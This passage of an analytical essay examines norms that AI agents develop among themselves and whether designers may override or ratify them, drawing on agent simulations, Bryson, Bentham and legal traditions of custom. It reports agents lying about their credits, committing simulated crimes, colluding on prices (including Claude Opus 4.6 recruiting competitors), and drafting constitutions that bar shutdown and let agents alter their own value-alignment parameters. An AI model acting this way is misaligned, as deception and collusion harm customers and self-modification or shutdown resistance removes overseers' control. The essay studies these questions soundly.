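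This is weak evidence for deferring to agents' norms, because the agents that lived under the rules did not make them. An optimiser chose the rules because they did well on a score that designers had written. The human baseline was also weak, since three general maxims are not enough to run a building site. The model-written constitution was at a disadvantage too. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print leaves out the score and describes the game as having no explicit winner. Claude also had one attempt, while the search had 30 rounds of feedback. A human engineer with the same simulator and feedback might well have discovered the value of depositing first.

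If anything, the result should encourage designers who want to override. With a simulator and a clear objective, they can search for better rules than the ones their agents follow. But these searches can fail. When Kumar and colleagues used one population of rules instead of three that exchanged their best versions, their three attempts reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255. The worst got stuck on rules under which agents spent 65 per cent of their actions communicating. If a process that scores every change can get stuck on a poor rule, a group of agents that never compares alternatives could do so even more easily.

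### Forty constitutions

No designer scored the agents in *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), so a score cannot explain the laws they drafted. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played six or seven characters, such as an idealist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary, who debated and drafted a constitution for a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. Six families of models produced 627 clauses in total.

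All 40 constitutions prohibited "digital slavery", and 38 had rules on shutting agents down, usually forbidding arbitrary shutdowns. Most also protected an agent's identity, guaranteed a minimum of computing power and gave special protection to vulnerable agents. Rules on fair procedure, irreversible environmental harm and deceptive design each appeared in about 88 per cent of sessions.

Some of this agreement came from the instructions, which included an explicit request for protections for vulnerable groups. Much of the rest resembles human law, which was presumably in all the models' training data. Outside the common core, each model family emphasised different themes. Half the clauses written by GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent of those written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

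Only 13 of the 40 constitutions contained any provision about humans. Nine of the 20 did when the instructions said that humans could enter the virtual world, compared with 4 of the 20 when the instructions said they could not. Two model families, Gemini and Mistral, wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mention humans. The omission doesn't show hostility, because both versions of the instructions told the characters to address the rights and obligations of AI agents, and neither asked for anything on people's behalf. But nobody asks delivery robots to write rules for pedestrians either, and if agents consider outsiders mainly when asked to, a designer should not expect their rules to protect outsiders by default.

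Some clauses might be good for agents and bad for the people responsible for them. Of 49 clauses on agents changing themselves, 41 gave agents the right to do so and none banned it outright. One constitution allowed agents to alter their own "value-alignment parameters", which would let an agent discard the values its developer had trained into it.

Many clauses would also be hard to apply. Of the 86 on ending an agent, only 18 specify who may do it, and 27 require due process or something similar without specifying who judges the case. No agents operated under these constitutions, so nobody had to work out what such clauses meant in practice. Ricaud and Galushko judged the drafts by reading them and by measuring how far their wording was from existing law, but that distance only shows how new a clause is, not whether it is good.

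As in the fishery, the procedure affected the result. The digital-rights expert character supplied 36 per cent of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to an opening proposal, while most of the others supplied about 15 per cent each. The expert always spoke first, because the program loaded the characters alphabetically by file name.

### Five towns under one constitution

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let agents amend the constitution they lived under. Ten agents spent 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could also punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings, although all three were crimes under the rules. The researchers ran five copies of the town that differed only in the models behind the agents.

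The designers gave each town five articles to start with. Under the first, an amendment passed if at least 70 per cent of all agents, not just of those who voted, were in favour. The proposer counted as a vote in favour, so in a town of ten a proposer needed six others. Staying silent had the same effect as voting no.

| Models in the town | Alive after 15 days | Articles added | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
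| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 32 | None |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 12 | Rose throughout |
| **Mixture of all four** | 3 | 15 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 0 | Little |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | 0 | Severe until all had died, within four days |

The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but cast no votes, so nothing could pass. The Claude town seems to be the best case for letting agents govern themselves, but its agents voted in favour 98 per cent of the time, despite instructions not to approve everything. Akkil and colleagues class anything above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping. The town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, agents asked others for help by claiming to have no credits when, according to the records, they had some. The same lie told to five agents counts as five. The number of new articles also does not show whether anyone obeyed them.

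The designers were also responsible for more of these laws than the table suggests. They instructed an agent called Flora to propose taxes and penalties, and to build an economy that would "punish inaction and reward impact". On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, which passed. The tax seems to have come more from Flora's instructions than from the agents discovering a useful rule.

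According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers said the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But fighting broke out in the Grok town within hours, when Blackbox punched Anchor. Blackbox's role description included "Take what you can", and Anchor's recommended physical confrontations. The roles explain that fight better than the passage of time does, but they can't explain everything, because the Claude agents had the same roles and committed no crimes.

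An agent's behaviour also seems to have depended on which other models were in its town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in a town of their own and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Kade, a Claude agent, had a clean record in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town it threatened Flora, a Gemini agent, and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. These comparisons are rough, since Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town and Akkil and colleagues report one run of each town in detail, though they say that repeated runs went broadly the same way. If the pattern holds, a designer cannot tell which rules agents will follow alongside other models by testing each model on its own.

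### Good for whom?

Each study measured something different, and each measure left somebody out:

| Study | What counted as good | What the measure left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rehm** | The group lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves | The fate of members the group expelled |
| **Kumar and colleagues** | Finished projects, survivors and little conflict | How the burdens fell on individual agents |
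| **Ricaud and Galushko** | Relevance to law, and novelty | How the rules would work for anyone living under them |
| **Akkil and colleagues** | Eleven indicators, including survival, crime and participation | Whether agents obeyed the laws they passed |

None of the three simulations included outsiders like the pedestrians on the busy pavement, so even a perfect score would show only that agents can make rules that suit themselves or their designer. The delivery firms face a choice between norms that agents developed without a plan and a designer's serious attempt to write better ones, but none of the studies compared the two.

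Researchers could test both by adding to Rehm's fishery a downstream village that depends on the same fish but has no vote. Some groups of agents would have only their informal norms, others would pass laws, and others would fish under a limit set by a designer who had practiced with the simulator. Researchers could then count how many villagers and agents go hungry under each arrangement.

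## May designers override agents' norms as they please, and at what cost?

On one view, the delivery firms may override the robots' left-hand rule without waiting for somebody to compare it with a designer's best alternative. They don't need to justify the decision either, because people make and own robots, and owners have no obligation to follow the habits of what they own.

### The artefact argument

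The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long defended the premises of this view. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people own robots outright and decide what robots want, either directly or by choosing how they will learn. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, not human beings. She says a robot can be frustrated only if somebody gives it goals it cannot meet, and will mind only if somebody programs it to. She concludes that we have obligations regarding robots, as we do regarding works of art, but not really to the robots themselves.

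Bryson's chapter is about household and military robots, not rules that robots develop among themselves, but the argument extends to such rules easily:

1. People make AI agents and determine their goals, directly or indirectly.
2. Whoever makes and runs a thing answers for what it does.
3. People who answer for a thing must be free to change how it behaves.
4. The agents' own habits therefore give nobody a reason to leave that behaviour as it is.

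A firm that puts learning machines on a pavement knows that they will learn something, so it would be negligent not to check what they learn, even though nobody planned their habits.

Bryson worries most about people who use machines to escape responsibility. When a train misses its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi. She thinks blaming a robot for what it does on a battlefield is like blaming the abuses at Abu Ghraib on a few "bad apples" among the privates. A firm would make a similar excuse if it told pedestrians that its robots had worked out for themselves how to travel in a column down the middle of the pavement. On this argument, designers may override agents' norms, and they have a duty to deal with any norm that hurts somebody.

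Some of this thinking has entered British policy. In 2010, two research councils invited Bryson and about two dozen others to work on how robots should fit into society, and the group wrote the Principles of Robotics. According to *Everyone should think about the ethics of the work they do*, these principles class robots as manufactured artefacts and as products, which should be as safe and secure as any others.

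The argument applies only to agents without moral standing. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, agrees that nobody should own a moral subject. Since people will own whatever they manufacture, she infers that they shouldn't manufacture moral subjects, but a developer could ignore this advice.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, raise a difficulty for the second premise. Makers can't reliably predict what a learning system will do, which leaves what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap". The blame may then fall on whoever is nearest, which Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. For example, a café owner who hires one robot for the afternoon might be blamed for the column despite having no control over it. Norms make the problem worse, because a single robot in the middle of the pavement delays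 hardly anyone, and each firm can say that its own machines did nothing wrong.

This shows that makers are not always held responsible for what they make, but it doesn't show that they shouldn't be. If no firm is held responsible for the column, the remedy is to decide in advance which of them must be, since the lack of a responsible firm does not give the robots' rule any standing.

The last step of the argument is wrong. The robots have no claim on their owners, but it doesn't follow that nobody else does. A farmer owes nothing to a hedge, but if it keeps a neighbour's sheep off the road, the farmer ought to talk to the neighbour before digging it up.

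### Bentham against custom

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, denied that custom had much authority even among people. In his day, much of English law existed only in the decisions of judges. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he wanted to end "the obscure system called custom" and put the whole law in writing, with the laws that concern everyone in a single volume.

Part of Bentham's objection concerned what makes something a law. In *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, completed in 1789, he held that law is whatever people with recognised power to make laws issue as law, even if they issue Ovid's *Metamorphoses*. Custom has no such source. *The Expositor, the Censor, and the Common Law* (Postema, 1979) quotes his complaint that written law has a legislator, a will and a known date of birth, while unwritten law has an unknown origin and "can never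 be finished".

Bentham also thought custom was unfair to people. He called judge-made law "dog-law", because people train a dog by waiting until it does something they dislike and then beating it. A newcomer's robots would learn the left-hand rule in much the same way, by getting stuck at crossings until they complied, and their owner would have had no written rule to read beforehand.

But Bentham's main target was the custom of judges rather than neighbours. Lobban (2022), in *Postema and the Common Law Tradition*, observes that what pleases judges may not match what the public expects. Bentham also accused lawyers of loving unwritten law as Egyptian priests loved hieroglyphics, because its obscurity kept them in business. No profession depends on the left-hand rule being obscure, and anyone with the logs could write it down in a sentence. The charge of obscurity would be fairer if only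 the established firms could read those logs.

Even Bentham relied partly on habit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law as custom* explains that he and his follower John Austin identified the sovereign as the one whom most people habitually obey. David Hume had gone further and traced law itself mainly to convention and custom. A designer's power over its own agents differs from a sovereign's because the designer can rewrite an agent that doesn't obey. A town council imposing a crossing rule on several firms would be more like Bentham's sovereign, since it would depend on the firms' habit of complying.

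### What developers tell their models about other agents

Developers have written something like the artefact argument into the rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should act on, from everyone else. It tells Claude to treat instructions from an agent that is not a principal as information, not orders, and not to join other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. By default, it gives no authority to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text, and another agent's messages may reach a model in either form.

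An agent may still follow a convention under such rules. If a robot knows that the others wait for the left, it can better predict where they will be, so it is sensible for it to wait too. But the agent on OpenAI's message board that wrote "We should obey collective" was treating the group as an authority, which neither document supports.

An AI agent can be a principal, though, because Anthropic's constitution defines principals by their role. When one agent directs others on a person's behalf, the others may have to give its instructions the same weight as a human manager's. A rule that spreads down such a chain of command has some authority even if no person wrote it, while one that spreads among equals has none.

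These documents set out what developers want, but models don't always comply. When choosing between two meaningless options, agents followed the majority even though nobody had asked them to agree. A designer who wants to abolish a norm will often have to do more than tell the agents it doesn't bind them.

### When agents hold prices up

Price-fixing is the strongest case for overriding. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment in which learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. As Anagnou and Salge describe it, the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at a range of prices. By Anagnou and Salge's tests, this is a clearer norm than most of what language-model agents have produced,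 because the behaviour converged, penalties maintained it, and the prices could have been different.

A norm of keeping fees high can last because a firm that breaks it earns less overall. Suppose two delivery firms let agents set their fees, and each firm earns £600 a day while both fees are high. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns £900 that day. The rival then cuts its own fee for three days, during which each firm earns £200 a day. Over the four days, the first firm earns 900 + 3 × 200 = £1,500, but it would have earned £2,400 by leaving its fee alone. The agents can keep to this norm without sending each other messages or understanding what a cartel is. Both firms benefit, while their customers pay higher fees.

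Language models can do the same. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that innocent-looking changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that sellers colluded more when they could write to one another, and that some models colluded more readily than others. In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, had recruited its competitors into fixing prices. Mukherjee and Chang add that buyers will have agents too, which could weaken or worsen such collusion.

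Competition law deals better with the vending machines than with Calvano's algorithms. American and European law forbid competitors to agree on prices, but they generally allow a firm to keep its price high because it fears a price war, provided it decides this alone. Two agents may therefore break no rule if each learns to expect retaliation and their owners have no contact. Authorities have concentrated on software that competitors share. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords, and a settlement proposed in 2025 restricted its use of competing landlords' private data. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that several firms use as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither measure clearly covers separate agents that learn independently to keep prices high.

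The law can therefore be more lenient toward a price norm that emerged without an agreement than toward the same norm when sellers explicitly agreed to it, though customers seem to have little reason to care about the difference. None of the arguments for respecting norms gives this one much support, because it serves no serious collective goal and its survival shows only that it suits the sellers.

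The case also shows a weakness in the view that designers may override norms as they please. The designers here are the firms, which profit from the norm and would want to keep it. On Bryson's argument, they are responsible for what their agents charge, but if they don't act on that responsibility, someone else must be able to make them.

### What an override can break

Bentham was much more cautious about abolishing rules than his attack on custom suggests. He called security the principal object of the law, and he thought people are secure only if they can count on keeping what they have. He wrote that a legislator, unlike a sculptor who can shape a block of marble at will, always finds people who already expect something. In one of his examples, the Sultan of Turkey took a dead official's whole fortune, and the official's children fell at once from wealth to misery.

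He kept to this concern even when he wanted to discard the old rules. In the late 1820s he proposed an emergency court to clear the backlog at the notoriously slow and expensive Court of Chancery. Lobban reports that the new court's judge was to ignore Chancery's rules, because they so often contradicted one another, and to decide each case by asking what would prevent disappointment.

People can come to rely on a norm among robots without knowing that it exists. A wheelchair user may choose a route because robots always seem to stop short of one ramp. A firm may have built its loading bay on the side of the depot where its robots wait least. Their reliance matters because they have made plans around the norm and will lose something if it goes, even if they lack the commitment that Valentini's theory requires of a norm's supporters.

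Bentham advised letting an unwelcome law take effect at a distant date, so that people have time to prepare. If the firms gave six months' notice of a right-hand rule, the wheelchair user could find another route, and the owner of the loading bay could move it or ask for help with the cost. People's reliance on a norm therefore usually affects when and how designers should override it, and only occasionally whether they should. Notice should be shorter when a norm is hurting people. Sellers may have budgeted for high prices, for example, but their customers overpay every day the change is delayed.

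A second limit follows from the artefact argument. A firm owns its robots but not the rule, which exists only because every firm's robots follow it. Researchers on multi-agent systems treat this as normal in open networks. *Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) assumes that different parties will control the agents and that often nobody will be able to monitor or constrain them all. If makers are responsible for what their machines do, a firm that reverses the rule for its own robots alone is responsible for the collisions that result.

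The last limit is that designers may not know which problems a norm solves. Bentham noticed that people feel the harms of law vividly but take its daily benefits for granted, as if they were part of nature. The same bias affects a designer who works from records. The firms' logs record every second that a robot spends giving way to the left, but not the jams this prevents. Haynes and colleagues point out that agents may solve problems their designers never foresaw, and a designer who doesn't know about a problem won't think to check whether the new rule also solves it.

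Hayek based a general case for deference on this kind of ignorance, but a designer can also reduce the ignorance. The firms could try the right-hand rule in one part of town for a month and count things they don't usually count, such as blocked ramps and complaints from shops. They should also keep a copy of the old software. Bentham warned that the fabric of the laws is easy to damage and difficult to repair, and a copy would at least let the firms reinstall the original.

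### Finding a norm and changing it

Haynes and colleagues divide managing emergent norms into three steps. The designer identifies a pattern that may be becoming a norm, evaluates whether it is beneficial, and then encourages or discourages it. They advise starting before agents begin to enforce the pattern. The designer also has to revisit settled norms, because circumstances change and a good rule can become a bad one or fade away.

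The last step is often harder than it seems. Army officers once kept duelling despite laws against it because other officers expected them to defend their honour. Seat belt laws, by contrast, changed drivers' behaviour quickly. A ban has to outweigh whatever the group does to people who obey it. Unlike legislators, designers of AI agents can remove the group's penalty directly. For example, the owner of the spinning robots could stop them from blocking one another, and the robots would no longer gain by spinning.

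*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested a system that automates much of this. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do and watches for sudden changes in their behavior. It then estimates which agents' actions led to the violations and adjusts those agents' rewards or patches their decision rules. The tests covered 87,480 simulated runs of two tasks, mostly with up to 100 agents. In some runs, as many as a tenth of the agents were saboteurs.

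| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Conditions with fewer violations than under ordinary training** | 96% of 324 |
| **Median reduction in violations** | 11.9% |
| **Median change in the group's total welfare** | 0.4% |
| **Median time to detect a violation under attack** | 71 steps |
| **Accuracy in naming the agent most responsible, with 10% saboteurs** | 97% |

The system worked consistently, but its effect was small. A reduction of 11.9 per cent would cut rule-breaking interactions from 20 in every 100 to between 17 and 18. A quarter of detections took more than 177 steps, and the effects on inequality among the agents were mixed. Alqithami also proves that if attackers lose more from interventions than they stand to gain, the share of bad interactions will stay below 100 per cent in the long run, but this guarantee is weak because a share of 99 per cent would satisfy it.

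The bigger limitation is that designers must define in advance what counts as a violation, for instance by setting a ceiling on inequality, so they have to do the hardest part of the evaluation before the system starts. The system would not flag the column of robots unless somebody had already listed pedestrians' delays, and it doesn't account for the benefits of a useful norm that nobody expected. Finding the agent most responsible also makes more sense for sabotage than for a settled norm, which every agent helps to maintain.

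### The cost of getting from one norm to another

Switching to a new rule can reduce agents' payoffs during the transition, even if the new rule is better. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and choose between rule A, which they all follow now, and rule B. Each agent gets 1 if both follow A, 1.5 if both follow B, and nothing if they follow different rules.

Let *p* be the share of agents that follow B. An agent that follows A meets another A-follower with probability 1 − *p*, so it can expect 1 − *p*. An agent that follows B can expect 1.5*p*. Switching to B pays once

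1.5*p* > 1 − *p*

which means once *p* is greater than 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent. Below that tipping point, agents that look after their own payoffs drift back to A. Above it, they move to B without further help.

The average payoff across the whole population is (1 − *p*)² + 1.5*p*²:

| Share following B | An A-follower expects | A B-follower expects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
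| **20%** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **40%** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **60%** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **80%** | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| **100%** | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At the tipping point the average has fallen from 1 to 0.6, its lowest value. It doesn't return to 1 until four in five agents have switched. The earliest to switch do worst. When a fifth of the agents follow B, each of them gets 0.3, while those that stayed with A get 0.8.

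This explains why the firm with the badly placed depot can't solve its problem alone. If it owns a quarter of the robots and switches them all to the new rule, its robots get 0.375 per encounter instead of 1, and everyone else's robots get 0.75. The other firms still do better with the old rule, so they keep it, and the whole town is worse off. If several firms with 45 per cent of the robots between them switched together, the rest would have a reason to follow.

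A small improvement is harder to reach than a large one. If B yields 1.02 points instead of 1.5, the tipping point rises to 49.5 per cent, and the average score at that point falls to about 0.505. Each encounter at the tipping point then scores nearly half a point less than under the old rule, and it takes about 25 encounters under the new rule to make up that loss. With B at 1.5, one encounter is enough. A rule that saves two seconds at a crossing may therefore not be worth a slow changeover, even if the old rule deserves no respect.

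The formula assumes that agents know the current mix and respond to it sensibly. Real models may not. In the naming game, the share of planted agents needed to overturn a settled letter varied widely between models. A designer would do better to measure the tipping point in a simulation than to rely on the formula.

An owner who can reset every agent at once avoids the loss, because agents following the old rule never mix with agents following the new one. The owner must still carry out the reset, and may harm people who relied on the old rule or lose some benefit of it that nobody had noticed. Several owners can get the same result if they all reset their agents on the same night. If they can't, they could change one district at a time, starting where few robots cross the boundary. Robots within the district would then nearly always meet others that follow the new rule, and most mismatches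 would occur at its edges.

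## What would it take for humans to ratify an agent norm?

If changing the left-hand rule costs more than it is worth, the delivery firms will keep it. But keeping a rule may not be the same as approving it, so anyone who insists on ratification needs to say what counts as approval. It might require a signature on each rule, a general permission, or perhaps only that nobody objects for a long time. Lawyers have dealt with this question for centuries, because people also produce rules that no legislator wrote.

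### How three legal traditions treat custom

The Catholic Church provides a clear example of ratification. The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* gives a custom the force of law only if a community of the faithful introduced it and the legislator, such as a bishop, approved it. Authority in the Church comes from above, so ordinary members cannot make a practice law just by following it for a long time. A designer who owns a fleet of robots could likewise treat their habits as binding only after approving them.

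Under canon law, a legislator can specifically approve a custom that goes against the law or beyond it. Otherwise, the custom gains the force of law after thirty continuous years. No further approval is needed then, because the code has in effect approved such customs in advance. If a law forbids future customs, only a custom that is a hundred years old or older than anyone can remember will prevail against it. The code for the Eastern Catholic churches, in IntraText's *CCEO*, also lets a legislator approve a custom early by consent, "even tacitly". Earlier canon lawyers counted silence as consent only if the legislator knew that the custom was forming and could easily oppose it.

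A custom must also be reasonable, and the community must have followed it with the intention of introducing a law. The robots' left-hand rule would fail the test of intention even after thirty years, because nothing suggests that the robots intend to do more than get across.

English courts upheld some local customs that departed from the general law. In Kent, for example, all of a man's sons inherited his land equally, although elsewhere the eldest took everything. According to Blackstone's *Analysis and Contents of Vol. 1 of Commentaries*, such a custom was legal only if it was immemorial, continued, peaceable, reasonable, certain, compulsory and consistent. A jury usually decided whether the custom existed, and judges decided whether it was legally valid.

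A custom was certain if people could tell what it required. A custom that land should pass to the worthiest relative was void, because nobody could say who that was. A custom counted as reasonable unless there was a good legal reason against it. Villagers could have a custom of keeping their animals off the common until 3 October, even if nobody knew why they had chosen that day. But they could not have a custom of waiting until the lord of the manor had put his own animals there, because he might never do so.

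The left-hand rule does well on both tests. Anyone can see whether a robot waited for the left, and the choice of side is as arbitrary and harmless as the choice of 3 October. The rule fails on age. A custom had to be older than living memory, and anyone could defeat it by showing when it began. The firms' logs show the month the left-hand rule began, and no norm among agents that keep complete logs could pass this test. Age was useful to the courts because people who had followed a custom for so long without dispute had probably consented to it. Anyone judging an agents' norm would have to look for that consent directly.

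International law has no legislator above the states that follow it. For a customary rule to exist, the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) requires a general practice that states accept as law. States roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but they do this as a courtesy and not because they think the law requires it, so it isn't a customary rule. The document also exempts persistent objectors, which are states that opposed a rule while it was forming and have kept opposing it. The firm with the badly placed depot might want a similar exemption, but its robots would still have to deal with the others at crossings.

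Canon law ratifies customs, while the other two systems mostly recognise them. The difference is whether a custom was already law before an official considered it. A custom contrary to Church law became law only with specific approval or after thirty years of observance. The Kentish rule of inheritance was already law, and a court only had to establish that it existed. Recognition still leaves officials some control, since English judges could reject an unreasonable custom. But it presupposes that the people who follow a custom are entitled to make law by following it. Nobody has shown that AI agents have this entitlement, so anyone who wants to give agents' norms legal force has more reason to ratify them, as the Church did, than to recognise them as existing law.

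### Agents that ask for a rule

Suppose four robots reach a crossroads at once, one from each side. Each must give way to the robot on its left, so all four wait. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) proposes a procedure that would let one of the stuck robots ask for a better rule.

The robot sends a request to its "synthesizer", a special agent responsible for a group of ordinary ones. The request describes the situation, gives the reason for a change and includes a draft rule if the robot can write one. The synthesizer can reject requests that don't warrant action. Otherwise it drafts a norm, for example that the robot with the lowest serial number goes first when all four sides are occupied.

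The synthesizer that drafted the norm then posts it on a discussion board that only synthesizers can read. Each synthesizer sees only part of the system, so the others may notice problems that the author missed, and the author has to defend the draft or revise it. If enough of them agree, the norm goes to a final decision-maker, the "Oracle", which can see the whole system. Once the Oracle approves the norm, synthesizers announce it and each robot decides whether to adopt it. If a large share of the robots break the norm, that is a reason to reconsider and perhaps remove it.

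Human approval is optional in this design because the Oracle can be a program. But Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that people may need to authorise changes when agents deal directly with humans or when a bad norm could be catastrophic. They also expect disputes when people and the system interpret the system's goals differently, and someone will have to decide which interpretation is right.

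This is a position paper, and its designers had not built or tested the system. The design also reverses the order in canon law, because the Oracle approves a norm before the agents start following it. It would help with the jam at the crossroads, where a robot can report a problem, but less with the left-hand rule itself, which the robots adopted without asking anyone.

### Agents that legislate under a human constitution

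*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives agents more power to make rules and moves most human judgement to a later stage. It is designed for agents with many owners, none of whom can instruct all the others. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a public blockchain and that anyone can read.

The rules have three levels. Humans write the founding contracts, which set the system's purpose and hard limits, and agents cannot change them. Humans also write the procedures for legislating, carrying out work and judging disputes. Below these, agents make rules for particular tasks, such as how to divide the work, how much to spend and what quality to require.

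An agent's proposal needs at least five sponsors. The agents see evidence about past performance, take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds. They then rank all the options, and the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes if at least 60 per cent of agents have voted. A program checks the result against the constitution, and another agent turns it into a contract by filling in a template. After a final check that the contract matches the proposal, the rule takes effect without human approval.

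Humans come in afterwards, through a panel of at least five people that can freeze an agent's activity, amend the constitution and order penalties. Every agent has a registered human owner, who puts down a deposit that the panel can take if the agent misbehaves. Ruan and Zhang expect that owners with money at risk will make their agents behave well, and that well-behaved agents will together make acceptable rules.

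The automatic check covers only four things: whether the budget is within bounds, whether agents have the necessary abilities, whether the rule respects the separation of powers, and whether the tasks fit together without contradiction. The column of robots on the busy pavement could pass all four tests, because none of them concerns pedestrians' time. The founding contracts could forbid blocking pavements, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

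When Ruan and Zhang published the design, they had run only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The main experiment, still in progress, would put 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no rules to the full system, with ten runs of each. A separate experiment would use up to 1,000 agents.

Even complete results would provide little evidence about human approval, because the experiment replaces the panel with fixed decision rules. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this makes the judges more consistent than people would be.

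The experiment also can't easily settle whether agents comply better with rules they made themselves. Research that the political economist Elinor Ostrom began has found that people comply better with rules they chose than with identical rules that somebody imposed. But the experiment would compare agents under contracts they voted for with agents under norms in their prompts. If the first group complies more, that might be because software enforces the contracts.

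### Carrying informal norms up to people

Neither design deals well with norms that agents already follow but never proposed. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) considers these norms directly. It starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. It uses these four functions to derive sixteen institutions for a society of agents spread across the internet.

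One of the sixteen, the "Moral and Communal" institution, would channel the informal ways agents regulate one another, such as warning each other about risky proposals, into a structured process that can pass matters up to human overseers. For the delivery robots, somebody would first have to notice that robots were refusing to give way to machines that pushed through. The institution would then describe the practice to people who could decide whether it should continue. Ruan says more about what the institution should achieve than about how it would do so, and leaves it out of the paper's four-stage plan for what to build first.

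In the empirical part of the paper, Ruan surveyed existing projects, including OpenClaw and Moltbook, using 64 yes-or-no questions, four for each institution, and found 12 of the features present. The Moral and Communal institution got one point out of four because Moltbook gave agents somewhere to interact, though it had no route for bringing their norms to human attention. The survey can show that an institution is missing, but not that building it would work. As Ruan notes, the evidence that Moltbook's agents had norms to pass on is contested.

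A partly built system could make things worse. Ruan gives the example of enforcing membership rules before agents have any way to appeal the loss of their place. Ratifying the left-hand rule could similarly hurt a small firm if the town started fining its robots for breaking the rule before the firm had anywhere to argue that a robot had good reason to go first.

### Forms of approval

These legal systems and designs use several kinds of approval, and the practical difference between them is clearest when the people in charge are busy and do nothing:

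| Form of approval | What people do | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm by norm** | Examine a norm and approve it | The norm has no standing |
| **By class** | Approve in advance all norms that meet certain conditions | Any norm that meets the conditions has standing |
| **Tacit** | Learn of a norm and choose not to object | The norm gains standing |
| **With an expiry date** | Approve a norm for a fixed period | The norm loses its standing on that date |

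A bishop's specific approval covers one norm at a time. The thirty-year rule covers a whole class of norms, and so in effect does AgentCity's automatic check, since people chose the conditions and a program applies them. Approval with an expiry date is rarer in this literature. Ruan mentions sunset clauses only in passing, as a partial answer to the worry about who should design the institutions that look after a society's values.

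A town council could combine these forms. It might approve every norm that affects only robots at their own depots, examine each norm that affects the pavement, and let each approval lapse after a year.

Tacit approval is the easiest kind to abuse. If a firm has never opened its logs, its silence isn't approval of the left-hand rule. The canon lawyers' two conditions, that people know about the norm and can easily object to it, are a sensible minimum. The firm with the badly placed depot knows about the rule and has objected, so its robots' continued compliance isn't consent.

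A rule with tacit approval can look like one that nobody has got round to changing. The difference matters when someone proposes a slightly better rule, because only approval gives the firms a reason to keep the old one that they can weigh against the gain.

### Too many norms to read

Agents can produce norms faster than people can review them. Suppose the robots in one region develop 200 new norms a month, and a reviewer needs two hours for each. Reviewing them one by one would take 400 hours a month, more than two people could do full-time.

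Ruan and Zhang describe a similar problem in software that agents build for themselves. The number of connections between parts grows with the number of parts multiplied by how many others each one calls on, so 500 parts that each call on four others have 2,000 connections to inspect. They propose recording every connection on the public blockchain, which would let people inspect the connections but wouldn't give them the time to do it.

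Approving habits by class would save much of that time. If 180 of the 200 habits fell into a class the council had already approved, reviewers could examine the other 20 and spot-check one in twenty of the 180. That makes 29 reviews, or 58 hours a month.

The spot checks would miss most of the harmful norms, though. Suppose five of each month's 180 norms are harmful. A random sample of nine will miss all five about 77 per cent of the time. Over a year, reviewers would expect to find about three of the 60 harmful norms. But they would probably find at least one, which is enough reason to redraw a class that was supposed to be safe. Spot checks are therefore better at testing the conditions for approval than at catching individual norms.

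Reviewers could also look where problems are more likely. Ruan proposes sampling agents' behaviour continuously and calling in a person when it shifts beyond a set limit. This would catch a sudden change, such as robots forming a column for the first time, more easily than a harmful habit present from the start.

Filtering by agents is riskier. In the design by Morris-Martin and colleagues, synthesizers decide which requests go forward, so a human Oracle would consider only those. Agents that overlooked pedestrians when they formed a norm might also leave them out when they reported it. Residents and shopkeepers should therefore be able to ask for a review themselves.

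### Norms that nobody has stated

People can approve a norm only if someone has described it to them, and many agent norms have no agreed wording. Morris-Martin and colleagues point out that when norms are implicit, agents can be confused about which one prevails, and different groups may follow different versions.

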